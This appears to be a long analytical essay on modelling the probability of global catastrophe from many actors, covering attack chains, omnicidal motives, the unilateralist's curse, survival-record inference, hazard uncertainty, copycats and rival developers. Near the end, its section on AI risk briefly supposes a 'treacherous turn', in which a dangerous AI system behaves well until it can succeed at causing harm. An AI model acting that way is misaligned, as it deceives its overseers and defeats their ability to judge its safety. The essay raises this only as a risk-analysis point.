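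The later stages tend to favour powerful actors. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of steps, with a few powerful actors and a great many weak ones, and finds that the likely perpetrator is a powerful actor. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that 10,000 weak actors each have a 30 per cent chance of completing each step, that ten strong actors each have a 90 per cent chance, and that all of them try. With ten steps, the expected number of successes is 0.06 for the weak actors and 3.5 for the strong ones. With three steps, it is 270 for the weak actors and seven for the strong ones. The paper likewise finds that weak actors quickly overtake strong ones as the number of steps falls. An analyst who gives everyone the same chance of success will therefore misjudge who is likely to carry out an attack, and how the risk changes when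 technology removes a step.

### Second and later attempts

Learning raises a group's chance on its second attempt, but prison, lack of money or low morale may prevent that attempt altogether. Suppose that a first attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, a second 10 per cent and a third 20 per cent, and that after each failure the group has an even chance of being able to continue. The chance of at least one success in up to three attempts is

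0.05 + (0.95 × 0.5 × 0.10) + (0.95 × 0.5 × 0.90 × 0.5 × 0.20),

or 14 per cent. Three certain attempts at a constant 5 per cent also give 14 per cent, so here the learning and the arrests almost cancel out. With the learning but no arrests the total would be 32 per cent, and with the arrests but no learning it would be 8.5 per cent.

Evidence from ordinary terrorism is consistent with this. *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks* found that deaths per attack rise as a group approaches a big attack and fall immediately after it. A group that learned and then faced a police crackdown would show this pattern, but so would one that gained members and money until it overreached. Only the first explanation implies that a group could become deadlier while staying small.

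Repetition also raises the chance of success much less when the failures have a common cause. If one group in ten has a method that works and the other nine have methods that never will, a randomly chosen group has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding on its first attempt and the same 10 per cent chance of having succeeded after seven. Seven independent attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance, would give it a 52 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

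### Who would want to

Motive is the least certain stage. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), Torres argues that the people matter at least as much as the technology, and compares two worlds. In the first, virtually every citizen has access to many kinds of world-destroying weapon. In the second, there is a single weapon, and only a quarter of the population can get it. The second world looks safer on technology alone, but if one person in a million would use the weapon there, and one in ten million would in the first world, the second has two and a half times as many people who both could and would.

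Torres later catalogued the people who might do it, using a simple test that FJehn describes: would this person press a button that instantly killed every human? Most terrorists would not, because rebels who want to free their country have no use for a world in which their countrymen are dead. Torres names four kinds of people who might:

- Apocalyptic terrorists want to hasten a prophesied end. James Ellison, who led an American militia, believed that a race war would bring about the Second Coming.
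- Some moral thinkers hold that only the prevention of suffering matters, and conclude that a world without people would be better.
- Radical environmentalists such as the Gaia Liberation Front want humans gone for the planet's sake. The group favoured a pandemic that would infect only humans.
- Idiosyncratic actors have private reasons. Eric Harris, one of the killers at Columbine High School in 1999, wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind.

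Torres adds two hypothetical kinds of non-human actor, misaligned superintelligent machines and hostile extraterrestrials.

The catalogue shows that such people exist, but not how common they are. It also mixes people who acted with people who only wrote. FJehn mentions a recent addition, the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs by a follower of "efilism", an ideology opposed to birth. FJehn notes that efilists have so far used only conventional weapons.

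Kallenborn and Ackerman accept that among eight billion people at least a handful will want to exterminate humanity. They doubt that one person could currently do it alone, and a group needs a shared ideology, which rules out most private grievances and delusions as motives. They find that such groups' ambition has "vastly outweighed their capability", and they consider success extremely unlikely in the near to medium term.

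Some of the best-known cases may not belong in the catalogue. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that Aum Shinrikyo wanted to start an apocalyptic war. But FJehn cites the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who interviewed members after the sarin attack and concluded that they expected others to cause a nuclear apocalypse, which they would survive to hold power in Japan. If Juergensmeyer is right, Aum counts towards an estimate of attempts to start an epidemic but not towards an estimate of deliberate extinction. This is another reason to define the event before counting actors.

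Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* that anyone with a car or some poison could already kill many people, and that hardly anyone does. This is good evidence that few people want to kill everyone, because most who do would presumably also be willing to kill dozens. It is not conclusive, since someone who wants to end all suffering may see no point in killing only dozens.

The sceptics have a strong case about the past, when very few people had the skill, but their evidence is much less informative about a future in which a hundred times as many people have it. Kallenborn and Ackerman also concede that nobody would be left to study a successful attack, and that failed attacks are a biased guide to what a successful one would look like.

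Torres has since moved some way towards the critics. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres 2023) proposes combining the catalogue with Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", in which one starts by asking who would be most responsible if a catastrophe had happened. Following Kemp, FJehn answers that it would be large institutions such as armies, fossil fuel producers and technology companies, which already have the means and have no wish to destroy anything.

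### Actors who mean well

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) quantify the unilateralist's curse with a simple model in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Each of N people estimates the value to the world of a step that any of them could take alone. Their estimates have independent random errors that average zero, and each person acts if their estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, and each person has a chance p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one person takes it is 1 - (1 - p)^N, the same formula as for malicious actors.

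The difference is in the size of p. Suppose the true value of the step is -1 and the errors in people's estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the value to be positive, and the highest estimate tends to rise as more people estimate it.

| People able to act | Average of the highest estimate | Chance that somebody acts |
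|---|---|---|
| 1 | -1.0 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 10 | +0.5 | 82% |
| 20 | +0.9 | 97% |

No actor in the table is biased, and the average estimate stays at -1 throughout. The outcome depends on the highest estimate, just as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimates the prize's value. Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples include Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that they "could do little harm". Many other people could have released rabbits there but had not.

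A dozen responsible institutions can therefore matter more to an estimate of catastrophic risk than a million other people. Esvelt writes that fewer than a dozen powerful nations have funded research to identify pandemic-capable viruses, generally to protect public health. If just one of them published a list of these viruses, that would be enough to create the danger. The table exaggerates the danger if the institutions share evidence and advisers, because their errors are then not independent.

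Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. They suggest that the successes may be more memorable than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some extra unilateral action did them good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses the same history as an objection. The objection has more force against a general rule of conformity than against the arithmetic. It suggests that many contested steps have a positive true value, in which case extra actors make a beneficial step more likely. The table applies to steps that are harmful on balance, and an analyst has to argue separately that a given step is harmful.

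### What a clean record shows

The absence of a catastrophe so far puts an upper limit on the per-actor probability, and that limit is easy to calculate. Many people also find this absence reassuring. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports that most of the Swiss life scientists consulted rated the risk of misuse as very low, and some noted that only one large-scale case had ever come out of research, the anthrax letters of 2001.

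Suppose capable actors have accumulated N actor-years without a catastrophe, and each has an independent chance p per year of causing one. The chance of this record is (1 - p)^N, or about e^(-Np). Setting this to 5 per cent gives Np = -ln(0.05) ≈ 3, so p is about 3/N. If p were any higher, the chance of at least one catastrophe would have been more than 95 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper bound on p, not a best guess, and a p of zero would also fit the record.

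If all 180,000 of Sotos's frequent authors had had the means for twenty years, they would have accumulated 3.6 million clean actor-years, which would put the upper bound on p at about 8 in 10 million per year. If the number of capable actors grew to 10 million, that bound would still allow about eight catastrophes a year. For 10 million actors to cause fewer than one catastrophe a century, p must be below one in a billion per year. Showing that it is would take three billion clean actor-years, which the 180,000 authors would need almost 17,000 years to accumulate.

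An inflated count of actors makes the record look more reassuring than it is. If only a tenth of the 180,000 had the means, the record contains 360,000 actor-years, and the bound on p is ten times higher. If nobody had the means, because nobody knew which virus to make, the record contains no relevant actor-years. An upper estimate of the number of skilled actors is therefore cautious when an analyst multiplies it by a known p, but reckless when used to infer p from a lack of disasters.

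The rule also works for attempts. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* reports that one database held 107 bioterrorist incidents as of its 2017 update. None of them started a pandemic. If every incident had been a serious attempt to start one, the upper bound on the chance of success would be about 3 per cent per attempt. If only five had been, the upper bound would be 45 per cent.

### Survival as evidence

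The rule of three assumes that someone would be around to record the catastrophe. Because an event that kills everybody leaves no observers, anyone who checks the record will find no such event, whether their world was safe or very lucky. This is called an observation selection effect.

Suppose the hazard over the past twenty years was either 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent a year. Humanity's chance of surviving would have been 98 per cent in the first case and 12 per cent in the second. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, it multiplies the odds in favour of the lower hazard by eight. The objection is that anyone able to consider the question will find that humanity survived, whichever hypothesis is true, so survival should not change the odds.

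The main reply is that survival was not guaranteed just because nobody could have observed the alternative. The philosopher John Leslie gives the example of a prisoner who is still alive after a large firing squad has fired. He could never have observed his own death, but he has excellent reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. The reply seems right for a period that began with people already alive, who could have listed both possible outcomes in advance. It is more doubtful for the Earth's distant past, when an early catastrophe would have prevented anyone from ever existing.

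Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark tried to estimate the rate of planet-destroying catastrophes in a way that survivorship would not distort. They reasoned that if such catastrophes were very frequent, almost all civilizations would have arisen much earlier than ours, and they used the Earth's formation date to derive an upper limit of one in a billion per year. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Adrian Kent argues that if the hazard is constant, a planet's chance of surviving long enough to produce observers is the same whenever it formed, so the rate cannot be inferred from the date. The limit would hold only if catastrophes could also prevent planets from forming.

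The problem is much smaller for events that leave survivors. A catastrophe that met Bostrom's threshold by killing 15 per cent of humanity would leave 85 per cent to record it, so the absence of such events in recent decades is close to ordinary evidence.

### Historical base rates

The historical frequency of events of that size provides a check on the whole chain of estimates. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. He found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population within a decade, which gives such events a probability of about 2 per cent a year. For events that killed at least 10 per cent, the probability was about 0.2 per cent a year. The probability was roughly inversely proportional to the share killed, so an event that met Bostrom's 15 per cent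 threshold would have a probability of about 0.13 per cent a year, or once in 750 years.

These rates are rough. Steinhardt suspects that earlier records are incomplete, because recorded catastrophes become more frequent in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Even recorded famines follow this pattern, although better technology should have made famines rarer. Major wars and famines have also become much rarer since about 1960, though he thinks the decline in war may not last.

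The base rates cannot give a per-actor probability, because all 17 of the worst events in Steinhardt's full list, which goes back beyond 1500, were wars, famines or epidemics, and none was the work of a lone attacker. He argues that the existence of a new technology is not enough to raise the risk far above the base rate, because people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe on this scale. But by the rule of three, even if a hundred technologies had caused no such catastrophe, the chance that the next one causes one could still be 3 per cent. He therefore looks for new technologies that share features with past causes, such as self-replication, and counts engineered pathogens and AI among these.

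Base rates can anchor the total. If a model of capable actors implies a 10 per cent annual chance of an event that kills 15 per cent of humanity, it implies that this one danger is about 75 times as great as all the historical causes combined. Justifying that estimate requires identifying what has changed since 1500 to make the danger so much greater.

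## Correcting for actors who differ, influence each other or are poorly known

The formula for combining small chances assumes that all actors are alike, that their probability of causing a catastrophe is known, and that they decide independently. Real actors don't fit these assumptions. A few scientists may be far more dangerous than the rest, Esvelt's estimate relies on a single known case, and news coverage can influence would-be attackers. Correcting for differences between actors and correcting for uncertainty about a shared probability both replace one probability with a spread of probabilities. If the average stays the same, the first correction lowers the chance of survival and the second raises it.

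### Known differences between actors

If 1,000 actors each have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year, civilization survives the year with probability 0.999^1000, or 37 per cent. If 999 of them are harmless and one is certain to cause a catastrophe, the average chance per actor is still one in 1,000, but the chance of survival is zero.

For a fixed average risk per actor, any variation between actors lowers the probability of survival. The proof uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, by which the nth root of the product of n non-negative numbers is never larger than their average.

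1. Actor i gets through the year without causing a catastrophe with probability 1 - pᵢ.
2. The ordinary average of these n numbers is 1 - p, where p is the average of the pᵢ.
3. By the inequality, the nth root of their product is at most 1 - p.
4. Raising both sides to the power n gives (1 - p₁)(1 - p₂)...(1 - pₙ) ≤ (1 - p)^n.

The left side is the true chance of survival and the right side is the equal-actor formula. They are equal only if all the actors have the same chance of causing a catastrophe.

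The correction for known differences between actors is usually small. If ten of the 1,000 actors have a 10 per cent chance each and the rest have none, survival is 35 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if every actor has the average chance. If two have a 50 per cent chance each and the rest have none, it is 25 per cent. Each actor adds -ln(1 - p), or p + p²/2 + ..., to the cumulative hazard. Using the average p gives the correct total for the first term, so the error comes only from the later terms, which are small when p is small. An analyst can therefore ignore the correction for 30,000 virologists, but not for three well-funded cults. If the analyst describes each actor by a hazard rate instead of a probability, known differences have no effect, because hazards add.

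### An unknown rate that all actors share

Now suppose that the 1,000 actors are all alike, but nobody knows how dangerous they are. There is a 10 per cent chance that every actor has a one-in-100 chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 90 per cent chance that all of them are harmless. The average is again one in 1,000. If the actors are dangerous, civilization's chance of survival is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent. The overall chance of survival is therefore about 90 per cent, compared with 37 per cent from the formula.

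The general case follows from Jensen's inequality. For a convex curve, one that bends upwards, the average height at several points is at least the height at the average point. The survival curve (1 - p)^n is convex because it falls steeply and then flattens out as p increases, so the average chance of survival across several rates is at least the chance at their average rate. When survival at the average rate is already unlikely, a much higher rate can lower the chance only slightly, but a rate near zero can raise it almost to 1.

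In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos says that any distribution around the mean of P, the annual chance per entity, would shorten survival, so his short lifetimes are a "best-case outcome" for a given mean. His example is a single entity with P = 1, such as someone who learns the technology specifically to end civilization. He is right about that example, where one known actor differs from the others, but wrong if P is a single unknown number that applies to everybody. His stated reason is the positive exponent in (1 - P)^(Ey), but that exponent makes the curve convex, which supports the opposite conclusion. Correcting for uncertainty about a shared P matters far more to his results than correcting for differences between actors, because his P is a guess that could be wrong by several orders of magnitude and the individual chances in his forecasts are tiny.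 His lifetimes are therefore too short for the average he assumes.

Bostrom's apocalyptic residual falls between the two cases. Suppose each of the 1,000 actors independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of being a committed attacker, who will strike successfully within the year, and is otherwise harmless for life. The chance that the group contains no attackers is 37 per cent, so the equal-actor formula gives the right survival probability for the first year. Its figures for later years are too low, because a group that survives the first year has no attackers in it. The survival probability stays at 37 per cent, whereas the formula puts it at 14 per cent after two years and 0.005 per cent after ten. If people keep joining the residual, as Ćirković thinks they do, the danger returns at the rate they join.

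The uncertainty correction applies only to repeated exposure. With one actor and one occasion, the chance of survival is 1 - p, which is linear in p, so only the average of p matters. *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay on uncertainty in estimates of AI catastrophe, led to a dispute over this point. Its headline figure of 1.6 per cent came from a geometric mean of odds, while the ordinary average of the same results was 9.65 per cent. A commenter objected with an example in which a fair coin decides whether you next flip a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time or one that does so 1 per cent of the time. The chance of heads on the next flip is 50 per cent, the ordinary average, whereas a geometric mean of the two probabilities gives 9.9 per cent. Another commenter pointed out that a geometric mean of odds, which the essay used, also gives 50 per cent here. The essay's author accepted the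 ordinary average for the coins but argued that the whole distribution matters more than any average. That may be true for deciding what to fund, but someone who wants the chance of a single event should use the ordinary average.

### The gamma model

Uncertainty usually covers more than two possible rates. The gamma distribution is a convenient way to spread it over all positive rates. It has a shape parameter a, a second parameter b, and a mean of a/b. When a is large, the analyst is nearly sure of the rate. When a is 1, the standard deviation equals the mean. When a is 0.1, the standard deviation is about three times the mean, more than half of the probability lies on rates below a hundredth of the mean, and a little lies on very high rates.

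Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use this distribution for rewards that may vanish at a constant but unknown rate. Averaging e^(-rate × t) over all the possible rates gives a survival probability of (1 + t/b)^(-a). The expected number of catastrophes over the period, m, is the mean rate times t, or at/b. Substituting m/a for t/b gives

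(1 + m/a)^(-a).

| Knowledge of the rate | Survival if m = 0.1 | Survival if m = 1 | Survival if m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 90.5% | 37% | 0.005% |
| a = 10 | 90.5% | 39% | 0.1% |
| a = 1 | 90.9% | 50% | 9% |
| a = 0.1 | 93% | 79% | 63% |

The correction has little effect on the probability of survival when the expected number of catastrophes is small, but a major effect when that number is large. With ten expected catastrophes, survival ranges from practically impossible to more likely than not, depending on how sure the analyst is of the average.

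Uncertainty about the rate raises the estimated chance of survival compared with a known rate equal to the mean, which a few very high possible rates pull upwards. This does not mean that ignorance makes the world safer, as people sometimes assume. An analyst who uses a typical rate, such as the median, will be too optimistic. With a = 0.1 and m = 10, the median rate is about one 170th of the mean, and treating it as certain gives a 94 per cent chance of survival instead of 63 per cent.

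*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* applies the same idea to expert forecasts. If the chance of nuclear war is known to be 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding it for a century is 0.6 per cent. If 5 per cent is an initial estimate open to revision, the chance of avoiding war rises to 17 per cent in the essay's model. The gamma formula gives the same result with m = 5 and a = 1. With more realistic inputs, the essay gives a 76 per cent chance of war within the century using simple compounding and 57 per cent using the model that allows for revision. Treating the rate as known also causes errors when converting a probability over a century to an annual rate. A 57 per cent chance over a century implies 0.84 per cent a year if the rate is constant, but 1.3 per cent in the first year if a = 1.

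The change is largest for the Fermi paradox. If civilizations have different hazard rates, spread around Sotos's average with a shape of 1, about one in 56 survives after 80 of his median lifetimes, instead of one in 10^24. These differences are real, but they are between whole civilizations that each face their own rate, so they raise average survival just as uncertainty does.

### Learning from safe years

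After t years without a catastrophe, the gamma model's estimate of the hazard rate falls from a/b to a/(b + t), so b is the number of safe years needed to halve the estimate. For a given initial estimate, a larger a means the analyst starts out more certain of it, and if the analyst is almost certain, safe years barely change it. If the initial estimate is 10 per cent a year and a is 0.1, then b is one year, and the estimate falls to 5 per cent after one safe year and 1 per cent after nine. If a is 1, then b is ten years, and the estimate takes ten safe years to fall to 5 per cent and ninety to fall to 1 per cent.

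The cumulative hazard is the sum of the falling estimates. For the case with a = 0.1, it is 0.46 over a century instead of 10, and e^(-0.46) gives the 63 per cent in the table.

The true rate may not have changed during this time. Demographers face the same problem when death rates fall in early life. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) cites a 1985 result by Vaupel and Yashin that if individuals face different but constant hazards, the frailest die first and the group's death rate falls, although nobody has become safer. Demographers cannot distinguish this from a real decline in individual risk using only the group's survival figures. Similarly, a long peace could mean that the world was always fairly safe or that it has become safer, and only the second would be a reason to credit recent policy.

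A survival record is evidence only about the hazards that people survived. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed to conclude that the annual chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below one in 87,000, and almost certainly below one in 14,000. They also test whether survivorship bias could explain such a long record. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and the ability to study fossils typically took a million years to develop, the rare species that developed it before going extinct would have done so unusually fast, and would look back on a history of about 1,000 years. A history of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence of a low extinction rate, unless scientific ability needs a nearly fixed and very long time to develop, which Snyder-Beattie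 et al. find implausible.

They add that the record offers no such guarantee against biological warfare or other dangers that our ancestors never faced. For a new technology, t goes back to zero, though some knowledge carries over. Pinker's point about cars and poison is evidence about motive, which will matter for the next weapon too, but it doesn't show whether an engineered virus would spread.

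### Copycats and common triggers

If a single act is enough to cause a catastrophe, imitators don't change the chance of at least one, because the first has nothing to copy. But an estimate based on a count of past attacks that includes copies will be too high. If attacks average one a year and 30 per cent are copies, treating them all as independent gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one in a year, while counting only the originals gives 50 per cent. If failed attempts inspire further attempts, however, the chance that one eventually succeeds goes up.

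Copying has a much larger effect on the chance of several catastrophes. In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015) fitted a model to American data in which each killing temporarily raises the chance of another. They found that a mass killing with firearms incites at least 0.30 new ones on average, and that the effect lasts 13 days. At that ratio, 200 original attacks lead to about 286 in total, because imitators are imitated too. In Bostrom's easy nukes scenario, where devastation takes about 240 destroyed cities, an expected 200 independent attacks give a 0.3 per cent chance of devastation. Adding imitators at this rate raises that chance to more than 97 per cent.

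The ratio is disputed. Lankford and Tomek, using a different definition and model, found no more clustering of mass killings than chance would produce. In response, *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* reports that, in a sample of 232 killings from 2006 to 2013, a contagion model fits the gaps between events better than chance does, with an excess of killings in the first few days after an event. *When severe violence becomes a script* notes that some of these studies test whether the overall rate rises, while others test whether particular killers imitated particular predecessors, so both sides could be right. It also reports Surette's conclusion that copying is more common in crimes for which the media supply usable instructions than in violence limited by motive. If so, a published method may attract more imitators than a publicized massacre. The figure of 0.30 for guns should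 not be treated as a measurement for pathogens.

A shared trigger, such as a war, affects many actors at once. If 100 independent actors each have a 1 per cent chance of acting in a given year, the chance that at least one acts is 63 per cent, and the chance that five or more do is 0.3 per cent. If they instead act only in war years, which come one year in ten, and each then has a 10 per cent chance, each actor's average yearly chance is still 1 per cent. But the chance that at least one acts in a given year falls to 10 per cent, and the chance that five or more do rises to nearly 10 per cent.

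That fall in the chance of at least one catastrophe assumes the average stays fixed. An analyst who estimated the 1 per cent from peaceful years has to raise the average to account for wars, and both chances go up. The same is true of a published recipe for a pandemic virus, except that the recipe stays public indefinitely, unlike a war, which ends.

### Deterrence and reform

Hijackings in the United States show how a series of attacks can also prompt the countermeasures that end it. Hijackers seized at least 130 commercial flights in a five-year epidemic that lasted until universal passenger screening began on 5 January 1973, according to Koerner's *The Year of the Skyjacker*. *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976* found that hijackings fell as capture and imprisonment became more likely and sentences became longer. *Testing a rational choice model* (2005) found that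 metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints significantly reduced the rate of new attempts.

Deterrence lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe and the chance of several, but it works only on actors who care about being caught, so it doesn't affect the apocalyptic residual. Screening should work better than sentencing against that group, because a metal detector can stop someone who is willing to die.

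Reform usually follows an event. If that event is a catastrophe, reform can lower only the chance of another, and it comes too late if the first kills everyone. A near miss, however, can prompt reform before any catastrophe. Suppose that the hazard is 2 per cent a year, that near misses come once in five years on average, and that the first one prompts reforms that halve the hazard. The chance of a catastrophe within 20 years then falls from 33 to 22 per cent. A technology that produces many small accidents may therefore be less dangerous than one that has none before a catastrophe that kills everyone. Sotos's model leaves out the effect of such reforms because it ignores near misses.

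### Rivals who match the least careful

Competitors can influence each other even when no attack occurs. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models several developers of one risky technology, each of whom chooses how much restraint to impose. Less restraint makes a developer's technology stronger and the developer more likely to win, but past a threshold that is the same for all developers and that none of them knows, the technology destroys them all.

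The catastrophe depends only on whether the least restrained developer crosses the threshold. A more careful developer gives up some chance of winning without making the world safer, so in equilibrium all the developers choose the same level of restraint. That level depends on the developer who values winning most, because that developer is the most tempted to go further.

In Polborn's example, the risk rises in proportion to recklessness, and the player who most wants to win values winning a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe. If a 10 per cent lead in strength improves a player's odds against one rival to about 4 to 3, the formula gives a 6.7 per cent chance of catastrophe for two rivals. If the same lead improves the odds to 17 to 1, the chance is 42 per cent, although both would much rather lose than die. These figures are for the best equilibria. There is always another equilibrium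 in which everyone is as reckless as possible, because no player can then reduce the danger alone.

In this model, the risk is highest with two rivals. With ten, the two figures fall to 2.6 and 21 per cent, because a small lead is less likely to beat nine others than to beat one. A single developer would be safer still. Rivalry therefore raises the chance of catastrophe, but the basic formula would badly misstate that chance. For ten developers with a 2.6 per cent chance each, it gives a total of 23 per cent. The actual total is 2.6 per cent because all ten are testing the same threshold at the same level. The chance that several cross it together is therefore also 2.6 per cent.

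The reassuring part of the result depends on holding the keenest player's values fixed while others join, but a new entrant may be keener than anyone already there. In the milder example, adding a third player who values winning three times as much raises the risk from 6.7 to 15 per cent. If each developer can also have accidents of its own, unrelated to any common threshold, those chances accumulate across developers in the ordinary way.

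### Whether AI risk compounds with use

Polborn notes that in any given simulation of a nuclear explosion, the probability of igniting the atmosphere is either 0 or 1. The Manhattan Project scientists' uncertainty was about whether they had the right model, so repeating the same test a hundred times would not have made the danger a hundred times greater.

*The role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty in quantifying*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses whether AI is like this. Its author used to argue that if running a system called "SketchyBot" for a month has a 5 per cent chance of destroying the world, running it for five years has about a 95 per cent chance (1 - 0.95^60 = 0.954). The author then realized that the 5 per cent might express uncertainty about a single fact. If SketchyBot is either completely safe or immediately fatal, running it for five years, or running a thousand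 copies, carries the same 5 per cent risk as running it for one day.

The post attributes the difference to the type of uncertainty. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) separates "aleatory" uncertainty, which comes from inherent randomness, from "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The post first held that risk compounds when it comes from randomness but not when it comes from ignorance. Commenters found exceptions to both claims. Training might set a system's values at random just once, in which case the risk would be random but would not compound. A well-meaning system might also fail on 1 per cent of questions, with no way for the user to tell which. The user's uncertainty is then due to ignorance, yet the risk compounds, and the chance of at least one failure reaches 63 per cent after 100 unrelated questions.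 Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci also argue, in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, that popular definitions of the two types contradict each other. As one commenter said, what matters is independence, meaning whether another use is a new chance of failure or the same chance again.

Some evidence suggests that everyday failures compound. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that a constant hazard rate explains why AI agents succeed less often at longer tasks. On that model, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete 80 per cent of tasks about 20 minutes long. But losing track of a long task is a very different kind of failure from having dangerous aims, so a constant rate of the first is little evidence about the rate of the second.

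Both sides are probably right about different dangers. Misuse and accidents can happen on any occasion, so their risk grows with use. Bad values that come from training are shared by all copies of a model. A similar distinction applies to the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe this century, most of which comes from AI. A commenter on the nuclear-war essay calls AI a "step risk", incurred once by moving to a new condition, as opposed to a "state risk", which builds up with time spent in a condition. It would therefore be a mistake to repeat the one-in-six estimate for every later century.

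Each new model brings a new risk. If a developer releases one every six months, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of having values that lead to catastrophe, the risk over five years is 40 per cent. If the same training method made all ten models safe or all ten dangerous, the risk would be only 5 per cent.

A safe record is also weaker evidence of safety for AI than for most other hazards. SketchyBot's inventor treats a safe first day as real but limited evidence because the system might make a "treacherous turn", behaving well until it can succeed at causing harm. If a dangerous system would wait like this, a quiet year is equally likely whether the system is safe or not, so it should not change the estimate of the risk.

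### Which correction an estimate needs

A probability quoted on its own does not reveal which of these situations it describes. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, observes that experts' figures for AI catastrophe are often best guesses in the absence of much empirical evidence, and recommends ways of expressing uncertainty besides a single probability. Before compounding any such figure, it helps to ask:

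1. **Does the spread describe different actors or doubt about one shared rate?** For different actors, multiply their individual chances of not acting. For a shared rate, work out survival under each possible rate and then average the results.
2. **Is any one actor very dangerous?** If nobody's chance is above a few per cent, differences between known actors hardly matter.
3. **Is the rate a mean or a typical value?** The gamma formula needs the mean.
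4. **Would another year or another use be a new chance?** If it would only repeat a test of the same unknown fact, do not compound.
5. **Does the safe record cover this technology, and would a danger have shown itself by now?** If not, do not lower the rate.
6. **Did the average already include wars, leaks and imitators?** If it did, treating the acts as independent overstates the chance of at least one and understates the chance of many. If it did not, raise the average first.

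## Allowing for access that spreads and defences that improve

The hazard rate of a dangerous technology rarely stays constant for long. Cheaper equipment and better instructions give more people access, which raises the rate, while vaccines, screening and policing lower it. The chance of surviving the whole period is still e^(-H), where the cumulative hazard H is the area under the graph of the hazard rate over that period.

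The chance of a catastrophe by the end of the period depends only on this area. Ten years at 2 per cent a year and a century at 0.2 per cent both give an H of 0.2, and so an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe. The shape of the graph still matters to anyone deciding when to act. A defence that takes fifteen years to build would come too late in the first case but remove most of the danger in the second.

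### A growing number of actors

Suppose that n0 actors have the means today, that their number grows at a continuous rate k, and that each has a constant chance p per year of causing the catastrophe. After t years the hazard rate is p n0 e^(kt). Adding this up from now until year T gives

H = p n0 (e^(kT) - 1)/k.

In the early years, when kT is small, this is close to p n0 T, the result for a constant number of actors. Later the exponential term dominates, and the last few years contribute most of the total. In Sotos's case of 10,000 actors, each with a one-in-ten-million chance per year, the constant model gives a median survival time of about 700 years. If the number of actors grows by 10 per cent a year, the median falls to 43 years.

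*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* includes a conversion between the two models. If a constant number of actors would reach a given cumulative hazard in y years, a number growing at rate r reaches it in ln(1 + ry)/r years. In Sotos's example, a median of 600 years shrinks to about 190 if the number of actors grows by 1 per cent a year, and to 41 if it grows by 10 per cent. The conversion does not involve p or n0, so it works for any median calculated from a constant number of actors. Growth has little effect on short estimates. At 1 per cent a year, a median of ten years falls only to nine and a half.

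Sotos warns that unlimited exponential growth becomes "nonsensical" over long periods, and he draws his graph with dotted lines once the number of actors has risen a millionfold. That increase takes almost 1,400 years at 1 per cent a year, but less than thirty at the much faster rates that some writers assume for biotechnology and AI.

### The "dangerous decade"

In their draft paper *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) argue that such growth concentrates nearly all of the danger in about ten years. They reason that the price of dangerous technology falls exponentially, as the price of computing has, so the number of people who can get it rises exponentially. The cumulative probability then goes from negligible to overwhelming within a few doublings. They thought this "dangerous decade" could begin as early as the 2020s.

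The draft first writes the survival probability as a product over time, using each year's own number of actors, which is correct. For its graphs, however, it takes a shortcut and multiplies the elapsed time by the final number of actors. The text includes a leftover question about why a growing number of actors cannot simply go into the formula for a constant number. It cannot because that formula would treat everyone who has access in year 17 as if they had had it since year 0.

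The graph starts with one actor and uses p = 0.00001 and k = 0.5. With the shortcut, the probability of a catastrophe reaches 50% after about 17 years. Adding up the hazard correctly gives about 21 years, when the model has roughly 35,000 actors. In a smaller error, the text describes a doubling every two years, but a k of 0.5 doubles the number of actors every 1.4 years. With a true two-year doubling, the probability reaches 50% after 29 years.

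The main idea still holds after these corrections. Once growth is well under way, the cumulative probability takes about 4.1/k years to rise from 5 to 95 per cent, whatever p and the starting number are. That is eight years with k = 0.5 and twelve with a two-year doubling. So if the number of capable actors doubled about every two years, there would be a dangerous decade. If it grew by 10 per cent a year, the same rise would take about forty years.

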